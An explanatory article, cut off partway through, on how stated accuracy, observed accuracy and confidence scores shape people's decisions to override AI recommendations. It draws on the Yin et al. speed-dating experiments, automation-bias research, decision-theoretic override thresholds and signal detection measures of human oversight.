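# How displayed performance figures affect people's willingness to override AI recommendations

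## What is an override, and what figures are overseers shown?

An override is a person's decision not to follow an AI system's recommendation, or to stop or reverse an action the system has begun. For example, a radiologist might dismiss a scan that software marked as suspicious, or a train controller might halt an automatic departure. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

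Many systems also show the overseer a figure for how well they perform, such as an overall success rate or a confidence score beside each recommendation. These figures are meant to help people accept good recommendations and refuse bad ones, and studies in laboratories, cockpits and hospitals have tested whether they do.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) provides a simple example. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk predicted the outcomes of forty real speed dates. For each date, they read the ages of one participant and the other person on the date, the qualities the participant valued in a partner, and the participant's ratings of the other person on those qualities. They then guessed whether the participant would want a second meeting. After seeing a machine-learning model's prediction, they could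 keep or change their answer. Some workers read in the instructions that the model's predictions were correct for 95% of the speed daters in an earlier test, and they saw that figure again beside every prediction. Others saw 60%, 70% or 90%, or no figure.

Suppose a worker answers "no", then sees the model's prediction of "yes" labeled "95% accurate". Keeping "no" is an override. Whether that is wise depends partly on how often the worker is right without help and partly on what the 95% measures.

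### Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence

The 95% in this case is a stated accuracy, which is the share of correct outputs in earlier testing. The overseer has to take it on trust. Observed accuracy is the share of correct outputs that people see or hear about while using the system themselves. Yin and colleagues provided it on a feedback screen after the first twenty dates, which showed the model's score and the worker's own. In their main experiment, the model got 80% of those twenty right, whatever stated accuracy the worker had read at the start.

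The researchers varied the stated accuracy without lying to anyone. They trained four models, which scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on a test set of 500 speed daters, and then used forty dates on which all four made identical predictions. Stated and observed accuracy also differ outside the laboratory, since the cases a system is used on may be quite unlike its test data. They can also differ by chance. A model that is right 90% of the time in the long run will get four or more wrong in about 13% of batches of twenty.

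Both of these figures are averages. A confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely one particular recommendation is to be correct, so it changes from case to case. "95% accurate" appears beside every recommendation, so it can make a person more or less willing to override in general, but it can't help them identify which one in twenty is wrong. Scores of 0.99 on one case and 0.6 on the next can help them decide where to look, but only if the system has good calibration, meaning that recommendations with a score of 0.9 turn out right about 90% of the time.

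### What an accuracy figure mixes together

An overall success rate also combines different kinds of mistakes. For example, a hypothetical system might screen 1,000 scans for a disease that 50 of the patients have. The base rate, or the share of all cases with the disease, is 5%.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the scan | 40 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 80 |
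| System clears the scan | 10 (false negatives) | 910 (true negatives) | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is an alarm about a disease the patient doesn't have, and a false negative is a failure to flag a disease the patient does have. The system is right on 950 scans out of 1,000, so its maker can truthfully print "95% accurate" on the screen. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 910 out of 950, or about 96%.

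A doctor looking at a flagged scan needs another number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 40 out of 80, or 50%, although the figure displayed beside the flag is "95% accurate". For a cleared scan, the matching number is the negative predictive value, which is 910 out of 920, or about 99%.

Predictive values also change with the base rate. If half of the 1,000 patients had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 95% of flags would be correct. At the original base rate, a program that cleared every scan would also be 95% accurate, but it would find none of the 50 patients with the disease.

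### Automation bias, misuse and disuse

The terms for relying too much or too little on such systems predate modern AI and come from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. Applied to single recommendations, misuse is accepting incorrect advice and disuse is rejecting correct advice. Newer papers often call these over-reliance and under-reliance.

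Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Operators often do both, a finding that Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) take as their starting point in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and many of those to designers who had set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate. Half of the flags from the screening system above are false alarms, and a doctor who notices may stop looking at them.

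Automation bias is narrower than misuse. It means following automated advice, or failing to act without it, when a person's own check would have shown the error. Following bad advice in this way is an error of commission. An error of omission happens when the system gives no warning and the person does nothing about a problem they could have seen.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA's Ames Research Center. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target, reported waypoints on a map and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed how to respond. They knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

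Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. The aid still improved performance overall, with aided students responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. Skitka did not vary any displayed performance figure, so the experiment is evidence that automation bias exists, but it does not test whether displaying a success rate makes it worse.

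Omission errors make overrides hard to count. When the aid gives no recommendation, the overseer has nothing to refuse, and most of the usual measures will not detect the error.

### How researchers measure willingness to override

Yin and colleagues used two measures that many later experiments adopted. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Suppose a worker's first answer matches the model's on 28 of 40 dates, and the worker switches to the model's answer on three of the other 12. The switch fraction is 25%, so the worker overrode the model in three-quarters of the disagreements. The agreement fraction is 31 out of 40, or about 78%, which makes the worker look deferential.

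For answers on a scale, such as a price or a drug dose, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice. For example, someone who first answers 100, is then advised 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30% of the way.

The agreement fraction has the more obvious flaw, since it counts people as followers when they would have given the same answer anyway. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues make this criticism in *Under what influence*, published in February 2026, citing four medical studies that covered 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the advice's effect on decision quality varied widely. Among clinicians reading MRI scans, the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer despite correct advice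 were about seven times the odds that the advice corrected a wrong answer.

The switch fraction avoids that objection but shares a more serious flaw with the agreement fraction. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was correct.

A small example shows how much this hides. A system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are correct. Ana overrides ten of them: eight of the wrong ones and two of the right ones. She ends with 96 correct decisions. Ben is more suspicious and overrides thirty, the same eight wrong ones and 22 right ones. He ends with 76, far fewer than if he had accepted everything. Carl overrides ten, as Ana does, but picks them at random, so that on average he catches one error and spoils nine correct recommendations. He ends with 82. Ben's override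 rate is three times Ana's and has bought no extra safety, while Carl's is identical to hers and nearly worthless. (Had Ben caught all ten errors, his 22 needless overrides might have been a fair price in a setting where one missed error kills someone. The counts alone don't settle that.)

What separates Ana from Carl is discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. To see it, researchers have to report acceptance of correct and of incorrect advice separately. The simplest way is to take the final decisions alone and count how much wrong advice people accepted and how much right advice they rejected. That still blames the advice for errors that people would have made without it. Experiments that record a first answer can be more exact, because in a yes-or-no task a disagreement can end in only four ways:

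| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Name in Campagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct adherence |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental overriding |
| right | wrong | right | corrective overriding |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental adherence |

The top two rows show how often a person who started with a wrong answer corrected it after receiving correct advice. The bottom two show how often a person who started with the right answer kept it after receiving wrong advice. The literature calls these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

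Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated how often people override correct and incorrect AI advice, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions in tasks on topics ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. When people initially disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it in 34% of cases. When they disagreed with incorrect advice, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. In every 100 decisions, there were about 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong. At those rates, people overrode the AI wrongly about 14 times and rightly about 10 times, so more than half of the overrides rejected a correct answer.

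People took up 34% of the correct advice that they disagreed with and 20% of the incorrect advice. The gap between these rates reflects how well people distinguished correct from incorrect advice, and it is small. The overall level of the rates reflects a general tendency to accept or reject the system's advice. A single switch fraction for the same data would be about 29%, which would hide the difference between the two rates. A displayed success rate could raise or lower both rates together without changing the gap. If an experiment reported only how often people switched, this would appear as an effect, and readers could not tell whether oversight had improved.

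Much of the evidence has this limitation. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians, 18 of which recorded what the clinicians did with the advice. Of those 18, eight measured agreement, seven measured switching, and only two measured agreement with incorrect advice separately. Asking people for their own answer first may also change the behaviour being studied. One experiment in the review found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment, so results from studies that ask for an answer first may not apply to workplaces where the recommendation comes first.

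### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

People's stated trust in a system does not always match whether they accept or override its recommendations, though it is much easier to measure. Trust is an attitude rather than an act, so people can trust a system and still overrule it because they feel surer of their own answer. Yin and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust from 1 ("I didn't trust it at all") to 10 ("I fully trust it"), and in their experiments the ratings followed roughly the same pattern as the behaviour.

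Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use of the automation. A designer who relied on trust ratings would overestimate how much behaviour had changed.

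Pooled correlations can also mislead. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, the pooled correlation between trust in the system and agreement with it was positive (r = .425). Within each of the three groups reported separately, the correlation was negative, though in one group it was too weak to distinguish from zero. This can happen when groups with higher average trust also have higher average agreement.

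People can rely more on a source they trust less. The students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more than on the experts, for largely social reasons. Skitka's student pilots underestimated their aid, guessing that its directives were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet they still followed about two thirds of its wrong directives with accurate gauges in front of them.

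## When should a performance figure change the decision to override?

A success rate should change a decision to override only when the overseer also considers how much harm each kind of mistake would do and what they know about the case. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, gives a rule for combining these. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares real people with an imaginary decision-maker who has the same information, interprets it perfectly and always chooses the option with the best expected outcome. The same approach gives a threshold for overriding.

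### The override threshold

Let M be the cost of following wrong advice and F the cost of overriding right advice. If the advice has probability p of being wrong, following it costs pM on average and overriding it costs (1 − p)F. Overriding is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If following wrong advice and overriding right advice are equally harmful, the overseer should override only when the advice is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If following wrong advice is four times as harmful, that threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the overseer should often override advice that is probably right.

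Suppose a bank clerk reviews payments that software has approved. Letting a fraudulent payment through costs $400 and holding up an honest one costs $100, so the clerk should override an approval when the chance of fraud is above 20%. The clerk knows that one warning sign, say a payee account opened that week, appears in 60% of wrong approvals and 10% of right ones.

If 95% of approvals are right, 50 in every 1,000 are wrong. The sign appears on 30 of those 50 and on 95 of the 950 right ones, so 30 of the 125 payments with the sign, or 24%, are fraudulent. The clerk should hold a payment with the sign. If 99% of approvals are right, the sign appears on six of the 10 wrong approvals and 99 of the 990 right ones. The chance of fraud is then 5.7%, and the clerk should let the payment go through.

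The two cases have the same sign and the same stakes but different success rates. People can therefore be right to override less often when the figure is higher, so a drop in overrides after they see a higher figure is not enough to show automation bias.

| Share of approvals that are right | Chance of error with the sign | Chance of error without it | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 23% | hold every payment |
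| 90% | 40% | 4.7% | hold payments with the sign |
| 95% | 24% | 2.3% | hold payments with the sign |
| 99% | 5.7% | 0.4% | hold none |

The best policy changes at success rates of 64% and 96%. Between those rates, the figure shouldn't change any decision. If an experimenter raised it from 70% to 90% and participants overrode the AI just as often, they might have been using good judgment rather than ignoring the figure.

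A similar rule applies when the overseer has an answer of their own instead of a warning sign. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows that when there are two options and either mistake would be equally bad, a worker should switch to the AI's answer if their confidence in their own is below the AI's accuracy. Someone who is 70% sure of their prediction about a speed date should ignore a model that is right 60% of the time and follow one that is right 90% of the time. A rise in the model's accuracy from 90% to 95% should not change that person's decision. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), which concerns AI lie detection, also says that better AI accuracy should increase reliance only if the AI goes from being less accurate than the person to being more accurate.

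Costs are harder to determine than the formula suggests, because the overseer's may differ from everyone else's. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a worker whose evaluator penalizes reliance on AI will keep some of their own answers even when the AI's are more likely to be right. If the AI is 80% accurate and the penalty is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, a worker who is 75% sure of their own answer will rationally override the AI, even though this is worse for whoever depends on the answer.

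When one kind of error does more harm than the other, sensible oversight can also mean rejecting many correct answers. Of the 125 payments the clerk should hold at a 95% success rate, 95 are honest. Berger and colleagues found that more than half of overrides rejected a correct answer, but this doesn't settle whether people overrode too often, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

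### What an average says about one case

The clerk's 95% is the share of approvals that are right, but a displayed figure usually covers every kind of output. In the screening example from the previous section, the system was 95% accurate overall even though half of its flags were false alarms. The harm from an error also depends on the output. If missing a disease is four times as bad as a needless follow-up, a doctor should dismiss a flag only when it is more than 80% likely to be false, but should question a clearance once it is more than 20% likely to be wrong. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) likewise finds that a person with such an aid does best using two different criteria, depending on what the system reports.

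People also override AI recommendations in an unrepresentative set of cases, those where they disagree with the system. Across the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right 77% of the time overall, but only about 62% of the time when people initially disagreed with it. A person's disagreement is evidence that the AI is wrong, so someone who applies the overall figure to a contested case without adjusting it will trust the system too much. And if the developers' definition of "correct" omits the harm that the overseer is there to prevent, the overseer cannot get the probability that the rule requires from the figure, whatever its value.

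Averages are relevant to individual cases, although some people go so far as to conclude that they aren't. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes a diagnostician who is right 74% of the time and has an aid that is right 87% of the time. The diagnostician may wonder whether the aid is wrong about this particular patient, and may not be able to find out. But if nothing sets the patient apart, the aid is still more likely to be right. A good reason to override would be something specific, such as knowing that a blood sample came from somebody else.

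A hunch can feel like specific evidence. In Sieck and Arkes's experiments, students judged whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that classified 77% of them correctly. They seldom looked at it, were less accurate than it was, and were highly overconfident. Telling them the right answers during training didn't correct this. More intensive feedback on their calibration did reduce their overconfidence, and they then used the equation more and judged more accurately. This feedback changed the students' estimates of their own accuracy, while the equation's accuracy stayed the same.

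### When a confidence score adds something

If a confidence score is calibrated and the overseer uses no other information, an overseer willing to accept up to a 20% chance of error should override whenever the score is below 80%. If the system is overconfident, so that advice scored at 90% is right only 70% of the time, the same overseer will accept that advice despite its 30% chance of error.

However, a confidence figure can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones. If a system is right 95% of the time, showing "95%" beside every recommendation is perfectly calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) distinguishes average accuracy from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a system's confidence separates its right outputs from its wrong ones. In its model, both affect how accurate the person and AI are together.

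Another problem arises when overseers have information of their own, which is usually why they are there. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that a sensible person can be unable to reach the best decisions even when the system's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. A sensible person here is someone who, other things equal, never becomes less inclined to act on a prediction because the system's confidence or their own is higher.

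A made-up example shows how this can happen. A system recommends treatment for 200 patients, half with a score of 90% and half with a score of 70%, and both scores are calibrated. The doctor has doubts about some patients in each group:

| | Doctor has doubts | Doctor has no doubts | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 90% | 10 of 20 right | 80 of 80 right | 90 of 100 |
| Score of 70% | 45 of 50 right | 25 of 50 right | 70 of 100 |

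When the doctor has doubts, recommendations scored 90% are right half the time, and those scored 70% are right 90% of the time. With a threshold of 20%, a doctor with doubts should therefore override the recommendation scored 90% and follow the one scored 70%, but the doctor could not tell this from the display. The scores are right on average over all patients but misleading when combined with the doctor's own judgment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose using people's own confidence to adjust the scores so that such reversals disappear. In a later card-game experiment with 703 people, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) found that better-aligned scores went with better decisions.

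### Suspicion and discrimination

An overseer who starts overriding more often may have become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious. Psychologists can separate the two with signal detection theory, which they use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

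The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong advice that the person overrides, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the share of right advice that they override. A function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination. The second, c, is the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before overriding. It is low for suspicious overseers and high for deferential ones.

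Among the three overseers in the previous section, Ana has a d′ of about 2.9. Ben caught as many errors as Ana but rejected far more correct recommendations, so his d′ is about 1.5. Carl overrode at random, so his is zero. If Ana became more suspicious without becoming more perceptive, she could catch nine of the ten errors instead of eight, but she would override about five correct recommendations instead of two.

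A suspicious or deferential criterion can be appropriate, depending on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. According to the paper, tests of checking usually contain few errors, so a person may catch all of them or none. The formula then gives an infinite value, and researchers have to adjust the counts and pool several tests.

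In the theory, the success rate helps determine how strong the evidence against the advice must be before the overseer should override. The required ratio between the evidence's likelihood under wrong advice and its likelihood under right advice is the odds that the advice is right multiplied by F/M. For the bank clerk, this is 19 × ¼, or 4.75, at a 95% success rate and 99 × ¼, or about 25, at 99%. The warning sign is six times as common among wrong approvals as among right ones, so the clerk should override at 95% but not at 99%. The success rate changes the threshold for overriding but not the clerk's ability to tell good approvals from bad.

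The benefit of changing the criterion varies by task. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time. They could have done much better by accepting more advice. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive. They scored 88% and the AI 84%, and their criterion was already near neutral, so only better discrimination would have helped much.

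Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used law-school admission questions. They split the shortfall from ideal performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of the shortfall, which was mostly discrimination loss. The main analysis used an optimistic ideal, close to knowing the answers in hindsight, but the result held under a more cautious one.

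One of their results fits the theory less well. In a reanalysis of the hotel-review experiment, people who saw the model's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words, with about the same reliance loss. The accuracy figure was the same for every review, so it is odd that it would help people distinguish between them. It may have led people to keep only the judgments they felt surest of, or the heatmap may have distracted the people who saw it.

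### Shared blind spots

The clerk's warning sign is absent from 40% of wrong approvals. At a 95% success rate, this means 20 errors per 1,000 lack the sign. The clerk should let all of them through, because a payment without the sign has only a 2.3% chance of being fraudulent. Even a perfectly chosen performance figure can't help overseers find errors that look to them like correct outputs.

An AI's agreement adds least when it works from the same evidence as the person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other has not yet given an opinion, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if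 the AI merely repeats the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, the chance stays at 6.5%.

Treating the repeated flag as independent evidence is called correlation neglect. In Amin and colleagues' model, people who correctly account for the overlap never do worse with the AI than alone, but those who neglect it can, particularly if the AI is weak and shares a moderate amount of their evidence. A higher success rate may not help much, since the AI may have improved on the cases that the person already handled well.

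Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much human correction could improve an AI's accuracy. They gave questions on knowledge, reasoning, factual accuracy and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model got 68.9% right, and the majority answer of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for when to override would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The best rule based on confidence scores reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

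Human and machine errors overlapped less on two of the three deception datasets. People noticed social manipulation and everyday signs of fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. Overrides could therefore correct more of the model's errors on those two datasets, but on the deception tasks the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The raters were laypeople, so specialists might have caught more errors, though stronger models would leave fewer to catch.

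### Do people reason like this?

One objection is that nobody multiplies odds when deciding whether to override an AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21, before and after an AI gave its opinion. About half of the participants also learned how the developers had trained the AI, how accurate it was overall and how often it gave each answer for people over and under 21.

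Under Bayes' rule, advice should move an undecided person more than a nearly certain one. If the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups, its advice should raise someone's confidence in its answer from 50% to 80%, but from 5% to only 17%. Participants instead changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly certain of. This happened with and without the accuracy information, and two non-Bayesian models described both groups of participants better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule did. The experiment recorded beliefs rather than overrides, but the same problem affects a benchmark that uses people's beliefs to judge when they should override.

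Professionals also depart from the benchmark. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which many radiologists replaced confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments, even though they knew the scores were well calibrated. The paper suggests that people fall back on rules of thumb because working with probabilities takes effort. If so, ignoring a score may sometimes be a reasonable way to save effort, and a fair benchmark would have to take that effort into account.

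In favourable conditions, people can come close to relying on an AI only when they should. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people identified everyday objects in distorted pictures. They saw an AI's suggestions, shaded to show its confidence, and were given the correct answer after every trial. Their accuracy was near the level they would have reached by always knowing whether to trust themselves or the AI. The researchers concluded that there was no automation bias, but their benchmark was someone who accepts every suggestion, and a person could follow a lot of bad advice and still beat it.

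The benchmark defines what counts as a mistake, and it can do this without describing how people think. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) points out that carrying an umbrella on a day that stays dry isn't an error if the forecast justified it. Similarly, accepting advice that turns out to be wrong isn't evidence of bias if a rational person with the same information would have accepted it. The benchmark also helps to locate a failure. A person may start with the wrong idea of how often the system errs, misread the display, update their beliefs badly, or reach the right belief and then choose the wrong action. A success rate mainly addresses the first of these problems.

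This defence means that researchers can call behaviour biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only ten met this condition in at least one version of the experiment.

Their example is a hypothetical study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants know that the AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they see its "confidence" in each prediction. They don't know how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence score takes account of which outcome the AI has predicted. If a participant followed a wrong prediction, researchers couldn't tell from the data whether that person relied too much on the AI or made a reasonable guess about what the numbers meant.

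## Does a stated success rate change how often people override?

People override a system less often when its stated success rate is higher, but the effect shrinks once they learn how the system has done on cases they have worked on themselves. Most of the evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who ran three speed-dating experiments with almost 3,800 workers.

### Before and after feedback

The first experiment had 1,994 workers. The model made the same predictions whatever stated accuracy the workers had read, so the researchers could attribute differences between the groups to the stated accuracy.

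On the first twenty dates, workers told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. Switching differed little between the 90% and 95% groups, or among the other three. The effect was clear, but stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often workers switched (eta squared = 0.061).

The threshold rule in the previous section could explain the gap between 70% and 90%. If most workers were between 70% and 90% sure of their own answers, raising the stated success rate from 60% to 70% or from 90% to 95% should have changed few decisions. The researchers didn't record how sure workers were, so this is only a guess.

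The feedback screen gave the model's score as 80%. The figure workers had read earlier still affected how often they switched on the next twenty dates, but the effect was smaller (eta squared = 0.014). Workers who had read 60% still switched less than those who had read 90% or 95%, but those who had read 70% no longer differed detectably from the higher groups.

Small bonuses made no detectable difference to how often workers followed the model, either before or after feedback. Everyone earned $1.50, and about half of the workers also earned ten cents for each correct final answer, up to $4 in total.

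Only 68 of the 1,994 workers matched or beat the model's score on the first twenty dates, so almost everyone would have scored higher by accepting all its predictions. In this task, a high stated success rate probably helped most people by making them more likely to accept the model's predictions.

### When the stated figure stops mattering

Yin and colleagues then tested whether the stated figure still affected people when the observed score was much worse or better. The table shows whether they could detect an effect on switching after the feedback screen.

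| Experiment | Workers | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Effect of stated accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | none, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | yes, but smaller than before |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | not detected |
| 2 | (same 757) | 60% or 90% | 100% | yes |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | yes, at all three levels |

In experiment 2, workers told that the AI had a 90% success rate initially switched to its answer more often than those told 60%. The difference remained after workers saw the AI get a perfect score, but the researchers could no longer detect it after workers saw the AI score 55%.

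Experiment 3 mainly tested the effect of observed accuracy. The model scored 55%, 80% or 100% on the first twenty dates, and then all workers saw the same set of another twenty dates with the same predictions. The higher the observed score, the more often workers switched to the model's prediction, regardless of the stated accuracy. But the stated accuracy also had an effect, even after the model had scored 55%.

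Yin and colleagues suspect that the two experiments had different results because the stated figures were further apart in experiment 3. This is plausible, since random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right about 50% of the time. Group size is unlikely to be the reason, as groups averaged about 190 workers in experiment 2 and 175 in experiment 3.

The experiments also differed in how accurate the model was on the second half. When the model scored 55% on the first half of experiment 2, it also scored 55% on the second half, compared with 80% in experiment 3. Workers never learned the answers for the second half, but a run of implausible predictions could have weakened any influence the stated 90% still had.

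A model that is right 90% of the time will get 11 or fewer right in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20 predictions. Workers who abandoned the stated figure after seeing that score had good reason to think it didn't apply to these dates.

A score of 16 out of 20 is much weaker evidence than the stated 90%, which came from 450 correct predictions out of 500. Combining the two gives 466 out of 520, which is still about 90%. For a model with a stated accuracy of 60%, the same calculation gives 61%. If the forty dates were like the test data, the stated figure should have kept nearly all of its influence after the feedback in experiment 1, but it lost about three-quarters of it, as measured by eta squared. The workers may have given too much weight to twenty cases, or they may have doubted that the test data resembled the dates they were judging, which is often sensible outside the laboratory.

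Workers were more reluctant to abandon a low stated figure than a high one. A model that is right 60% of the time would get twenty out of twenty only about once in 27,000 tries, so a perfect score is about as strong evidence against a stated 60% as a score of 11 is against a stated 90%. But after seeing a perfect score, workers who had read 60% overrode the model more often than those who had read 90%.

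### Comparing the system's record with one's own

In experiment 1, workers followed the model more after the feedback screen than before it, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and had just learned that it scored 80%. If they had been comparing its observed score with its stated accuracy, they should have followed it less.

To look for a better explanation, Yin and colleagues examined 176 workers whose own scores were above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed score. For example, a worker in this group might have read that the model was 60% accurate, then scored 70% while the model scored higher. The group's switch fractions rose by between 11 and 23 percentage points, although the rise was statistically clear only among those who had read 60%. If workers had been comparing themselves with the stated accuracy, this group should have followed the model less.

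The best explanation for these results is that people compare the model's observed score with their own, and follow the model more if it scored higher. The one exception was in experiment 2, where some workers had read that the model's success rate was 90%, then saw it score 55% and scored even lower themselves. These workers did not follow it more, perhaps because their disappointment with the model cancelled out the effect of the comparison.

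This analysis was exploratory, and all the workers received feedback, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the rise. But the comparison would be reasonable, and Yin and colleagues suggest encouraging it by asking people to try a task alone before they use the system. Otherwise people may not know how good they are at the task.

People also weigh the advice against their own confidence in a particular case. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. This held after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right.

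Without a stated score, people tend to judge a system by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, used the same speed-dating task and began with twenty dates on which most people felt sure of their answers. The model gave the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. When participants had no information about its performance, they relied more on a model that had agreed with them more often. In a second experiment, participants learned that the model had scored either 50% or 80%. This score largely determined how much they relied on it, and agreement no longer mattered.

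A performance figure can stop people from favouring a system that shares their mistakes. Most people were confidently wrong about some of Lu and Yin's dates, so a model that always agreed with them had to be wrong about those dates too. But Lu and Yin point out that agreement and disagreement can contain useful information, which people will miss if they look only at the score.

### Seeing the errors

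The feedback screen in the speed-dating experiments showed that the model had made mistakes, but not which ones. Watching a system make mistakes one at a time can have the opposite effect on people's willingness to use it.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants, that varied whether people saw a statistical model's results but did not display a success rate. In the first study, people played admissions officers and forecast how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. First, some saw fifteen of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made fifteen forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

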